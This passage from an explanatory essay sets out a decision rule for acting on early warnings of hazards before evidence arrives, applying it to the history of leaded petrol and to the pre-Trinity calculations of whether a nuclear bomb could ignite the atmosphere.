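# When waiting for evidence of a hazard proved costly or wise

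## Waiting for evidence or acting on argument

In the 1990s and 2000s, governments had to decide whether to pay for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions immediately or wait until research showed more clearly how much harm a warmer climate would do. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, calls these approaches "act, then learn" and "wait and learn". The same choice arises whenever there is a reasoned argument that something is dangerous but nobody has yet seen it cause the harm. Regulators faced it over leaded petrol in the 1920s, physicists before the first nuclear test, and biologists when they learned to splice genes. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence face it now, because some of its hazards may become observable only once they are dangerous.

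A hazard is something that could cause serious harm, whether or not it has done so yet. People often first argue that a hazard exists by using a pre-empirical argument, which relies on theory, a known mechanism or an analogy because nobody has yet observed the harm. They also use such arguments against hazards, as when a physicist calculates that a feared reaction would die out. An early warning is a reasoned public case that a hazard exists, made before the harm is established. It is a missed warning if it was right and nobody acted on it in time, and a false alarm if the hazard turned out not to exist or not to matter.

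Latency is the delay between exposure to a hazard and visible harm. Carbon monoxide in a closed room has almost none, while asbestos can take decades to produce a tumour. When latency is long, exposure usually continues in the meantime, so by the time the first cases appear, many more people have already had enough exposure to become ill later.

The burden of proof determines whether those who say a thing is safe or those who say it is harmful must produce the evidence. It matters most when there is little evidence, because the side that carries the burden then loses by default. The Kehoe rule, named after a scientist who worked for the leaded petrol industry, put the burden on the critics. Under the precautionary principle, a much-criticised family of rules, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection.

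### A rule for acting early

Suppose that decisive evidence about a hazard will arrive after some waiting period, and that a precaution exists which would prevent the harm. Four quantities then settle whether to take the precaution now:

- p, the chance that the hazard is real
- L, the total harm if it is real and nobody ever acts
- f, the unavoidable share, which is the fraction of L that nobody can prevent any longer once the evidence is in
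- C, the cost of the precaution during the waiting period

| | Hazard real (chance p) | Hazard not real (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | C | C |
| Wait | f × L | 0 |

The table leaves out whatever happens after the evidence arrives, because it is the same in both rows. If the hazard is real, everyone takes the precaution from then on, and if it is not, everyone drops it. Acting now therefore costs C in either case. Waiting costs f × L with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of p × f × L. Acting now is better when

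p × f × L > C.

Suppose a hazard has a one in ten chance of being real (p = 0.1), its total harm would be 1,000 in some unit (L), and a precaution costs 20 in the same unit (C). If three tenths of the harm becomes unavoidable during the wait (f = 0.3), waiting causes an average harm of 30, so the precaution is the better choice. If only a tenth does (f = 0.1), the average harm is 10 and waiting is better. The two options break even at f = C / (p × L) = 0.2.

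Two people can thus agree on how likely a hazard is, how bad it would be and what the precaution costs, and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how much harm would become unavoidable during the wait. Comparing the whole expected harm, p × L = 100, with the cost of 20 is right only if waiting means never acting. The precaution's effectiveness also matters. One that prevents only half of the harm is worth 15 at f = 0.3, which is less than its cost of 20, so waiting would be better.

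Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version of this rule. Suppose a road authority can pay C to grit the roads tonight or risk a loss L if ice forms. If the chance of ice is q, doing nothing costs q × L on average, so the authority should grit when q exceeds C / L. Richardson derives this result in *Predictability and economic value* and traces the reasoning to work by Ångström in 1922. Studies that Richardson cites put the ratio at about 0.125 for winter gritting and between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchard owners, who should therefore protect their fruit even when damage is quite unlikely. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, uses the same calculation to measure what the forecasts are worth to users.

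The forecasters' rule is the special case f = 1, because gritting a road after the ice has gone prevents none of the harm. When f is smaller, the probability needed to justify action rises to C / (f × L). In the worked example it is 2% at f = 1, nearly 7% at f = 0.3 and 20% at f = 0.1. A low probability is therefore enough to justify action when none of the harm can be prevented later, but a much higher one is needed when most of it can.

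Much of the climate dispute fits this frame. Sunstein cites a 2000 estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that delaying emission cuts for ten years would cause a "trivially small" net loss, which means the two sides of the inequality nearly balance. The judge Richard Posner argued for early cuts because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long that their effect is practically irreversible. His argument supports a high f without assuming that catastrophe is any more probable.

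### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that decisive evidence will arrive, that people can lift the precaution if the hazard proves unreal, and that the precaution itself will not prevent the evidence from arriving. In real cases, at least one of these assumptions is often false.

The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* notes that delay generally gains nothing when the ignorance cannot be resolved. If the evidence never comes, all of the harm is at stake, so f is effectively 1, but the precaution also has no end date. At 20 per period, five periods of precaution cost 100, as much as the whole expected harm in the example. The choice is then whether to take the precaution permanently or not at all. Waiting produces evidence only if somebody is looking for the harm with an instrument or a study that could detect it.

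More often evidence comes and is less than decisive. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, work through the case of an organiser with an outdoor event on Saturday. Cancelling on Thursday costs C₂, cancelling on Friday costs the larger sum C₁, and bad weather on the day costs L, which is larger still. Friday's forecast will be better than Thursday's but can still mislead. Write p′ for the chance, as judged on Thursday, that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to cancel, and p̂ for the chance of bad weather after a Friday forecast good enough to go ahead. Waiting then costs, on average,

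p′ × C₁ + (1 − p′) × p̂ × L,

and the organiser should cancel on Thursday if C₂ is less than that. Suppose the three costs are 20, 40 and 200, and p′ is 0.3. If a reassuring forecast is wrong one time in twenty, waiting costs 19 and is just worth it. If it is wrong one time in ten, waiting costs 26 and the organiser should cancel at once. So the value of waiting depends heavily on how far one could trust good news. When Jewson and colleagues tried their method on real temperature forecasts it did better overall than three simpler schemes, though the best of those beat it at some settings.

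A precaution that nobody can lift costs more than C. Firms may have scrapped machinery, or a law may have gathered defenders who will not let it go. Let K be the further cost of a precaution that stays in force after the evidence has cleared the hazard. Those who act early pay K whenever the hazard is not real, those who wait never do, and the condition for acting now becomes

p × f × L > C + (1 − p) × K.

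In the example with f = 0.3, a K of only 15 raises the right-hand side from 20 to 33.5, which reverses the answer. K has more weight when the hazard is less likely to be real.

A precaution has the same extra drawback when it stops the evidence from being gathered. A ban on a chemical ends the exposure that would have shown whether the chemical harms people, so opponents can never show that the ban was needless. Sometimes animal tests, experiments in sealed laboratories or a small trial can supply evidence with a fraction of the full exposure. If the only informative test is full-scale use, people have to choose between protecting themselves from the possible harm and finding out whether it is real.

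### Option value and irreversibility

Economists came to the question of waiting by studying decisions about forests. According to Sunstein, Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cutting when the future value of the preserved forest is unknown. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Both showed that planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

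A small example shows why. Say that logging will be worth 60 next period, and that the standing forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with even odds. A planner who works with averages compares 60 with 50 and fells the trees. A planner who waits for the answer keeps the forest if it is worth 100 and logs it if it is worth nothing, which comes to 80 on average. The difference of 20 is the option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Felling now makes sense only if an extra period of logging brings in more than that. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form:

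option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out. The average of the better of two things can never be less than the better of their averages, so option value is never negative. It does not depend on any dislike of risk, and it disappears if nobody will learn anything.

Delaying development can allow time for valuable discoveries. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, describe a wild perennial relative of maize found in a remote part of Mexico that was slated for development. If the area had been developed before the discovery, nobody would have known what was lost. One estimate, which they call highly conjectural, is that a successful cross with farmed maize might have saved American growers on the order of $4 billion a year in seed and field preparation.

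The word "waiting" can mislead here, because in the forest cases it means not taking the irreversible step. When a hazard threatens permanent damage and the precaution is easy to lift, carrying on as before is the irreversible step, and taking the precaution keeps the option open. But the precaution may be irreversible too. Cutting emissions ties up capital that nobody can recover, and Sunstein adds that it may push countries towards nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own. A technology given up for safety can be hard to recover once the engineers have moved to other work, and people permanently lose the help it would have given them in the meantime.

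Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a numerical example of both kinds of irreversibility. A policy with a sunk cost of $2 billion would end the emission of 300,000 tons a year of a pollutant that decays by 2% a year. The pollutant's social cost is now $20 per ton per year, and in ten years it will change to either $10 or $30, with even odds. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the policy, whose benefits are worth $2.5 billion. But waiting ten years is better by $87 million, because there is an even chance that the policy will prove unnecessary and the $2 billion will never be spent. Changing one assumption can reverse this result. If the pollutant decays by only 1% a year, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $162 million. If it decays at the original rate but society can recover 90% of the policy's cost by reversing it, acting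 now is better by $98 million.

Pindyck also found that more uncertainty can favour waiting. If the possible social costs are $0 and $40, the average is unchanged and the bad case is worse, but the gain from waiting grows to $506 million. In the bad case society still adopts the policy after ten years, and in the good case it has avoided a larger mistake. This result depends on damage rising in proportion to the amount of pollutant. If there were a threshold past which no later policy could help, the bad case would matter much more. The choice between acting and waiting therefore depends on which loss is larger, which is more likely, and how much of each could be recovered, not on irreversibility alone.

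### Good decisions and good outcomes

If a regulator faces ten separate hazards, each with the numbers of the worked example and f = 0.3, and takes the precaution every time, on average nine will be false alarms. The regulator will have spent 200 and prevented 300 of harm, all of it from one hazard, and anyone who looks at the other nine will think the money was wasted. If f = 0.1, the regulator should wait every time. On average, one of the ten hazards will then do 100 of harm that an early precaution costing 20 would have stopped, and the decision to wait on that hazard will look negligent. In both cases, every decision was right given what the regulator could know.

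People find it hard to judge decisions separately from their outcomes. In the five studies in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, along with the outcomes. Although the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had had, they rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the outcome was favourable. The first study had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and found the bias again.

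Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. It differs from outcome bias, in which someone may correctly remember that the chance of harm was one in ten and still condemn the person who accepted it. Someone with hindsight bias remembers the chance as far higher, and so misjudges the evidence the decision maker had. Histories of missed warnings are especially prone to this error because a historian who knows which warning came true can easily overlook the others that reached the same decision maker that year. Successful precaution creates the opposite problem, because a warning that people heed in time can look like a false alarm when the harm never appears.

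A fair judgment of any such case, from leaded petrol to particle colliders, therefore has to answer four questions:

1. What was the argument? Its strength at the time, including the strength of the replies to it, is the best guide to p.
2. What evidence could have come, and when? The answer depends on latency and on whether anyone was looking, and it fixes how much harm had become unavoidable by then.
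3. What did the choice cost? This calls for a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened had the other decision been taken.
4. Was the choice right on what people then knew, however it turned out?

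## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

From the 1930s to the 1970s, nearly all the petrol sold in the United States contained lead, which physicians had known to be poisonous since antiquity. Public health scientists objected before leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and again at a federal conference in 1925. The manufacturers replied that nobody had shown any harm to the public. That remained true for decades, largely because almost nobody outside the industry was looking for harm. Independent researchers measured the damage in the 1970s, after two generations of children had breathed the exhaust.

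### Engine knock and two ways to stop it

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of air and fuel vapour, and a spark then ignites it. Higher compression lets the engine turn more of the fuel's energy into motion. Around 1920, ordinary petrol limited how far the mixture could be compressed, because under high compression part of it exploded ahead of the flame instead of burning smoothly. Drivers heard a metallic knock when they climbed a hill, and the explosions could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, told a federal meeting on leaded petrol that cars of the time used only about 5% of the energy in their fuel (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925).

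On 9 December 1921 Kettering's laboratory found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the premature explosion of fuel in the cylinder. The engineer Thomas Midgley, who later developed the CFC refrigerants, led the search. Tetraethyl lead is an oily liquid that breaks up in the heat of the cylinder into fine particles of lead and lead oxide, which interrupt the chemical chain reactions that cause knock. Two to four grams were enough for a gallon of petrol and cost about a penny, according to *Ethyl*, Kovarik's 2005 history of the additive. Much of the lead left the car through the exhaust as dust. General Motors, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the product through a joint company, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, and kept the word "lead" out of its name.

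Ethanol, or ordinary alcohol, also stopped the knock when it made up 10% to 20% of the fuel. In October 1921 Midgley drove a high-compression car to an engineers' meeting on a 30% alcohol blend and praised the fuel's "tremendous advantages". By April 1925, with the lead business under way, he told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. A Commerce Department report printed the following month noted that about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends, as Kovarik documents.

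The cost of the alternative, alcohol, is harder to settle. Midgley put alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company reported production costs of 10 to 20 cents. In a gallon of fuel that was one-fifth alcohol, the alcohol would thus have cost 40 cents by Midgley's figure or 2 to 4 cents by Ford's, compared with a penny for lead, although it would also have replaced a fifth of the petrol. Later experience supports the lower figures. In the 1930s about 2,000 American filling stations sold an alcohol blend called Agrol at the same price as leaded petrol, though it cost dealers an extra penny to handle and the plant closed by 1939. This history appears in Needleman and Gee (2013), *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter in one of the European Environment Agency's collections of early warnings.

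### Warnings and deaths before the conference

In October 1922, four months before sales began, the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the assistant surgeon general that leaded petrol could be "a serious menace to the public health". He thought lead oxide dust would probably stay close to the ground on busy roads. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz (1985) traced this warning through the government's files. The Public Health Service considered running its own experiments, but a division director advised against them. He argued that the work might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel should show whether it was dangerous. He recommended relying on the industry for data.

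Surgeon General Hugh Cumming therefore asked DuPont's chairman in December 1922 whether the companies had considered the public's health. Midgley replied on their behalf that they had given the matter "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was nevertheless confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Sales began on 1 February 1923. The petrol was thus tested through public use, as the director had proposed, but nobody had arranged to examine the people exposed.

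General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust from leaded petrol. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By August 1924 the companies had obtained a clause requiring their "comment, criticism, and approval" before publication.

The first visible victims were the workers who made the concentrated additive. In late October 1924, men at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Rosner and Markowitz count five deaths and 35 severe poisonings among 49 workers. Kovarik counts seven deaths at Bayway and at least twelve more at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the fuel. The Bureau of Mines published reassuring results from its animal tests the day after the fifth man died, and critics at Harvard called the study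 inadequate. One flaw was that the investigators had kept the cages well ventilated, so lead dust could not build up as it would in a street or garage.

The deaths drew attention to tetraethyl lead but did not settle whether exhaust harmed the public. Workers absorbed the concentrated liquid through their skin and lungs, whereas motorists bought it diluted to about one part in 1,300, and pedestrians breathed what remained after combustion. These differences let the companies treat Bayway as a problem of factory discipline.

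### The conference of 20 May 1925

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales on 5 May 1925. Two weeks later Cumming held a one-day meeting in Washington with representatives of industry and labour, physicians and state officials. He had no legal power to ban the fuel.

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had studied war gases and car exhaust, tried to calculate how much lead the public would take in. He and a colleague had already measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets at about one part in 10,000 of air. Burning a gallon of leaded petrol yields roughly known amounts of carbon monoxide and lead, so he could estimate one from the other. He calculated that a man breathing street air for ten hours would take in about half a milligram of lead, which he acknowledged was an upper limit because it assumed that all the lead left the engine. Kobert, an authority on poisons, had estimated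 that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct lead poisoning. Henderson added that many painters and typesetters already carried as much lead as their bodies could tolerate.

Rosner and Markowitz also quote Henderson's best-known forecast, from the same period, that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Joseph Aub of Harvard had a similar worry, based on the total quantity of lead. He estimated that cars would scatter 50,000 tons of it across the country each year if all American petrol contained the additive. He wasn't certain this would poison anyone, but he thought somebody should first prove that it wouldn't.

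Robert Kehoe, a young physiologist from Cincinnati and a consultant to the companies, took the opposite view of the burden of proof. He promised that if anyone showed "an actual hazard" to the public, the company would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment". Until then, a material so useful for saving fuel should not go "into the discard on the basis of opinions". Alan Loeb named this position the Kehoe rule. Drawing on Loeb's work, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) explains that the rule would have given the right answer if lead in petrol proved harmless, but if it proved harmful, the public would bear the harm until somebody had proved it, while the companies went on selling.

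In 1975 J. F. Cole, a defender of leaded petrol, pointed out that the critics' rule also had a weakness. Nobody can prove that a substance has no ill effects, recognised or unrecognised, so a demand for proof of harmlessness can block anything indefinitely unless its supporters say how much evidence would satisfy them. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, had come closer to a workable standard by asking that the fuel's use not be extended until there was adequate information about it. But she also doubted that any rules could make it safe, because an inspector can control a factory but not a whole country.

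### The committee's study and the case for waiting

The conference endorsed the pause in sales and asked for a publicly funded investigation by seven independent experts, to report by January 1926 if possible. The committee had too little time to follow newly exposed people, so it looked for men in Dayton and Cincinnati who had used leaded petrol since 1923. The results are in the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

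| Men examined | Number | Signs of lead in faeces and blood |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | Small amounts of lead; 12% had stippled red cells |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | Practically the same |
| Garage and fuel workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | Somewhat more than in drivers |
| Garage and fuel workers, leaded petrol | 57 | More again; 15% above 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash |
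| Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | 61 | Over 80% above 0.3 mg; over 90% had stippled cells |

Stippled cells are red blood cells with small dark dots, a known sign of lead absorption. The design was careful for its time. One physician took each man's work history and gave him a number, and the other examiners did not know which group each man belonged to. The workers from the dusty plants served as a check that the tests could detect lead poisoning.

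The committee found no definite case of poisoning from leaded petrol after exposures of about two years. It concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that the states regulated it. It acknowledged that it had studied few subjects over a short period, and that conditions might change if use became widespread. It warned that longer experience might reveal "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character" even from small amounts of stored lead. (Kovarik, and also Needleman and Gee, misquote this passage as "of obvious character", which reverses the committee's point.) The committee said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and that Congress should pay for it to continue.

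There was a respectable case for letting sales resume. Americans had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol by May 1925, and health officers had found nobody poisoned by ordinary use. The president of the American Public Health Association told the conference that large-city statistics gave no reason for a ban. Geologists expected oil to run short within a few decades, so fuel economy was more than a commercial excuse. Physicians recognised lead poisoning by colic, palsy and anaemia, and had no evidence that amounts too small to cause those symptoms could affect a child's mind.

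But the study could not have detected the harm that mattered most. All 252 subjects were adult men, and only 134 had used or handled leaded petrol. Even with no cases among 134 people, the true rate could be more than 2% at the usual 95% level of confidence, which would mean millions of people in a country of over 100 million. The estimate of street exposure was even weaker. Kovarik reports that a committee member, Reid Hunt, estimated about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, based on an Ethyl laboratory test in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. By the 1960s city air contained at least fifty times as much, though growth in traffic accounted for part of the difference.

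By the rule for acting early set out above, a longer pause would probably have been the committee's better choice, given what people knew then. The hazard had a sizeable chance of being real. Lead was a known poison that builds up in the bones, and almost everyone would be exposed. The unavoidable share of the harm was also large, because nobody could remove the lead that people absorbed while waiting for evidence. Acting early would have meant the cost of extending a sales stop already in force, or paying somewhat more for alcohol. Permitting sales with continued monitoring was at least defensible, but sales resumed without the monitoring.

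### Why the evidence took half a century

Sales resumed in June 1926. The Public Health Service declined to fund further studies and accepted Kehoe's argument that the research should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned". Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors gave an initial $130,000 for a laboratory in Cincinnati. Kehoe directed it while he was also Ethyl's medical director, and he became the country's dominant authority on lead. Another federal committee met in January 1959 to consider raising the permitted amount from three to four cubic centimetres per gallon. Its members prepared by rereading the bulletins of 1925 and 1926 (U.S. Public Health Service, 1959).

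Competitors were no freer than scientists to criticise leaded petrol. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop disparaging Ethyl petrol, which it called "entirely safe to the health" of motorists and the public.

Industry funded Kehoe's research, but one of his central measurements was correct. He found lead in almost everyone he tested, including men in Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold leaded petrol. At the 1925 conference, Howard Haggard of Yale took the Columbus results as a sign that lead was already spreading from cars. Aub disputed the results because he had found no lead in the excreta of normal New Englanders. Kehoe eventually came to the mistaken conclusion that lead was a natural part of the human body, which could cope with it below a certain threshold. He looked for an unexposed population in a farming village outside Mexico City, found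 lead in the people, food and utensils there, and took this as confirmation.

Researchers look for lead's effects by comparing people who have more of it in their bodies with people who have less. If the comparison group has also absorbed lead, the difference shrinks and researchers can miss a real effect. In early 1925, Kehoe found that the treated and untreated guinea pigs in his laboratory contained the same amount of lead, because dust from returned cans of the additive had drifted into the room where he kept them all. He told the conference that the accident had spoiled the experiment. As leaded petrol spread, the comparison groups in studies of people absorbed lead too.

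The injury was hard to detect, which added to the delay. Poisoned refinery workers had collapsed within days, but a child who loses a few points of intelligence looks like any other child, and no doctor can tell what that child would have scored without the lead. The harm was slow to appear, and most of the victims would never have a recognisable disease. Only a comparison of many children could reveal the loss, and until the 1970s nobody with money to spend on lead research had made a large enough one.

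### Patterson, Needleman and the phase-down

The first effective challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. To do so he had to keep modern lead out of his samples, and he found it everywhere, including in his own hair. In 1965 he published an estimate that the typical American carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead. He put the lead content of pre-industrial air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, against about 1 microgram in the cities of his day, a 2,000-fold increase. Polar ice and ocean sediment laid down before the industrial revolution later confirmed that most of the lead was recent. They gave him a record of a world without the exposure, which Kehoe had looked for in Mexico.

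Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper before publication. He thought Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended printing the paper so that others could see its faults. The criticism had some basis, since Patterson had shown that the exposure was unnatural but not that it made anyone ill. He inferred the harm from a general principle of toxicology, that the body's response to a poison rises continuously with the dose and begins below the level at which a doctor notices symptoms. He repeated the argument before a Senate subcommittee in 1966, a week after Kehoe had told it there was no evidence of danger. By then Patterson had lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

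Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, supplied the missing evidence on health. Blood shows only recent exposure, so he used milk teeth, which store lead over years. For a study published in 1979, he and his colleagues collected teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston and tested the intelligence of those with the highest and lowest lead levels. The 58 with the most lead had an average IQ of 102.1, and the 100 with the least averaged 106.6. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences in family background, including the parents' intelligence and education. Teachers, who did not know the lead levels, also rated children with more lead as more distractible and less able to follow instructions.

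Industry representatives dismissed a difference of about five IQ points as small. It is small for one child, but Needleman and Gee point to its effect on a whole population. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everybody lost five points, 4.8% would score below 70, and the share above 130 would fall from 2.3% to 1%. The study was observational and could not exclude every other difference between the families, but later researchers found losses at much lower levels of lead. In the 1960s, American health authorities considered a child's blood lead level elevated at 60 micrograms per decilitre. They had cut that threshold to 30 by the end of the 1970s, and later work found effects below 10.

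The phase-down had already begun when Needleman published, mainly to protect catalytic converters rather than children. General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit the converters to meet new limits on exhaust, and lead ruins the platinum in them. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a separate health rule requiring refiners to reduce the lead in all petrol in stages. Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that nobody had shown that lead in the air had poisoned anyone. They won at first, but an appeals court upheld the rule in 1976. The judges wrote that under a precautionary law, regulation "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". The ruling ended the legal force of Kehoe's principle for leaded petrol, 51 years after he had stated it.

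During the dispute, the EPA also estimated that removing the lead would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. In a newspaper advertisement, the industry put the waste at a million barrels a day.

Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. If petrol had been the only source to decline, it would have supplied about three quarters of the lead in people's blood at the start (0.37 ÷ 0.50). Other sources were also shrinking, so the true share was probably lower, but it was still far more than the industry had admitted. Refiners could have produced this evidence at any time by removing lead from petrol in one region and not in another. The phase-down lowered blood lead within a few years, but it could not undo the harm already done to children, because lead's damage to a developing brain is mostly permanent.

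### What the delay cost

The fullest American estimate of the IQ lost to childhood lead exposure comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They took blood-lead measurements from national health surveys since 1976 and used the consumption of leaded petrol to estimate children's levels back to 1940. They then converted each birth cohort's exposure into lost IQ points, using the relationship found in earlier studies. For Americans alive in 2015, the total was about 824 million points, or 2.6 per person, with the heaviest losses among people born between 1951 and 1980.

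The levels for those born before the mid-1970s are reconstructions, since no national survey had measured them. The total covers lead from every source, including paint and water pipes, but even if petrol accounted for only half, the loss would exceed 400 million points. Because the losses are concentrated among people born after 1950, a proper follow-up to the 1926 decision would have prevented most of petrol's share even if it had taken twenty-five years to lead to a ban. The failure to follow up therefore did much more of the harm than the committee's original decision.

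Estimates of the worldwide benefit are much less secure. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, although many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel. The United Nations Environment Programme, which had campaigned for the phase-out, said that ending leaded petrol would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion a year. Both numbers rest on a single study from about 2010 by Tsai and Hatfield of California State University. Any such estimate involves applying relationships measured mostly in rich countries to places with few blood-lead surveys, and assigning a monetary value to lives and intelligence. Tsai and Hatfield also credited the phase-out with 58 million fewer crimes a year, but the link between lead and crime is far more disputed than the link between lead and IQ.

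In a paper first published online in December 2024, McFarland, Reuben and Hauer extended their American reconstruction to mental health. They estimated that childhood lead exposure had caused 151 million additional cases of mental disorder in the United States by 2015. This estimate depends on the same reconstructed blood lead levels, and on associations between lead and psychiatric symptoms that researchers have studied in far fewer people than lead's effect on IQ.

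## Nuclear tests that went ahead on calculation, 1942 to 1954

In the summer of 1942, one of the physicists planning the first atomic bomb warned that it might start a nuclear fire in the air. Researchers could have measured the effects of leaded petrol on people at any time after it went on sale, but the physicists could not wait for evidence of this hazard, because the first explosion to confirm it would have killed everyone on Earth. They relied on calculation instead and tested the bomb in July 1945. In March 1954, scientists from the laboratory that designed it relied on calculation again for a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. The bomb exploded with more than twice the force they expected, and radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands.

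### Could a bomb ignite the air?

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, while fusion releases it by joining light ones. Because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires extreme heat. At a small conference in Berkeley, California, the physicist Edward Teller proposed using a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until it fused. He then asked whether the same heat could set off a reaction in nitrogen, which makes up nearly four fifths of the air. If each patch of burning air heated the next enough to ignite it, the reaction would spread around the world.

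In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later led the bomb project's theoretical division, described what followed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Berkeley group, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated how readily two nitrogen nuclei would react and found a chain reaction "incredibly unlikely". He said this soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer, but that Compton never saw the calculation and stayed uneasy. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton later recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that they needed further experiments to confirm that the air was safe.

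### Energy released and energy lost

At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the bomb, Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski for a fuller calculation. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated August 1946 and usually known as LA-602. Their approach would also work for an ordinary fire, which goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it.

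Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can rearrange themselves into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. These fragments share the energy with other nuclei and, more slowly, with electrons. The electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and because air is transparent to those X-rays, the energy escapes from the hot region. The report compares the two rates in a single number:

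safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy released per second.

As long as the safety factor stays above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose values that exaggerated the danger. In one version they ignored the electrical repulsion between nuclei and assumed that they would react whenever their paths brought them into contact. They also assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

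The margin did shrink as the temperature rose, which the report called "disquieting". Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes a value of only about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV (about 116 billion degrees). Bethe (1946) estimated that the air around a bomb of that period reached only about a million degrees, so the narrow margin applied to air roughly 100,000 times hotter. Reaching such temperatures would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to a passage of the report quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In a hot region that large, the electrons would also lose energy to light, which would widen the margin again.

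Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless ended the report with some doubts. They saw a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause catastrophic contamination worldwide. They thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

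### What the physicists knew before the first test

The first test, Trinity, was on 16 July 1945, 13 months before the date of the report, but the main calculation had been done earlier. The official history of Los Alamos in *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) records that the question received "the most careful attention" in the early period of the project. According to the history, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60 at a temperature of 3 MeV, and a fission bomb's temperature was less than a hundredth of that. Hawkins wrote this passage in 1946, so the figure of 60 may include some later refinement. Bethe told Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" before Trinity, and that his only worry on the day was that the bomb might not go off properly. Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the test would set fire to the atmosphere.

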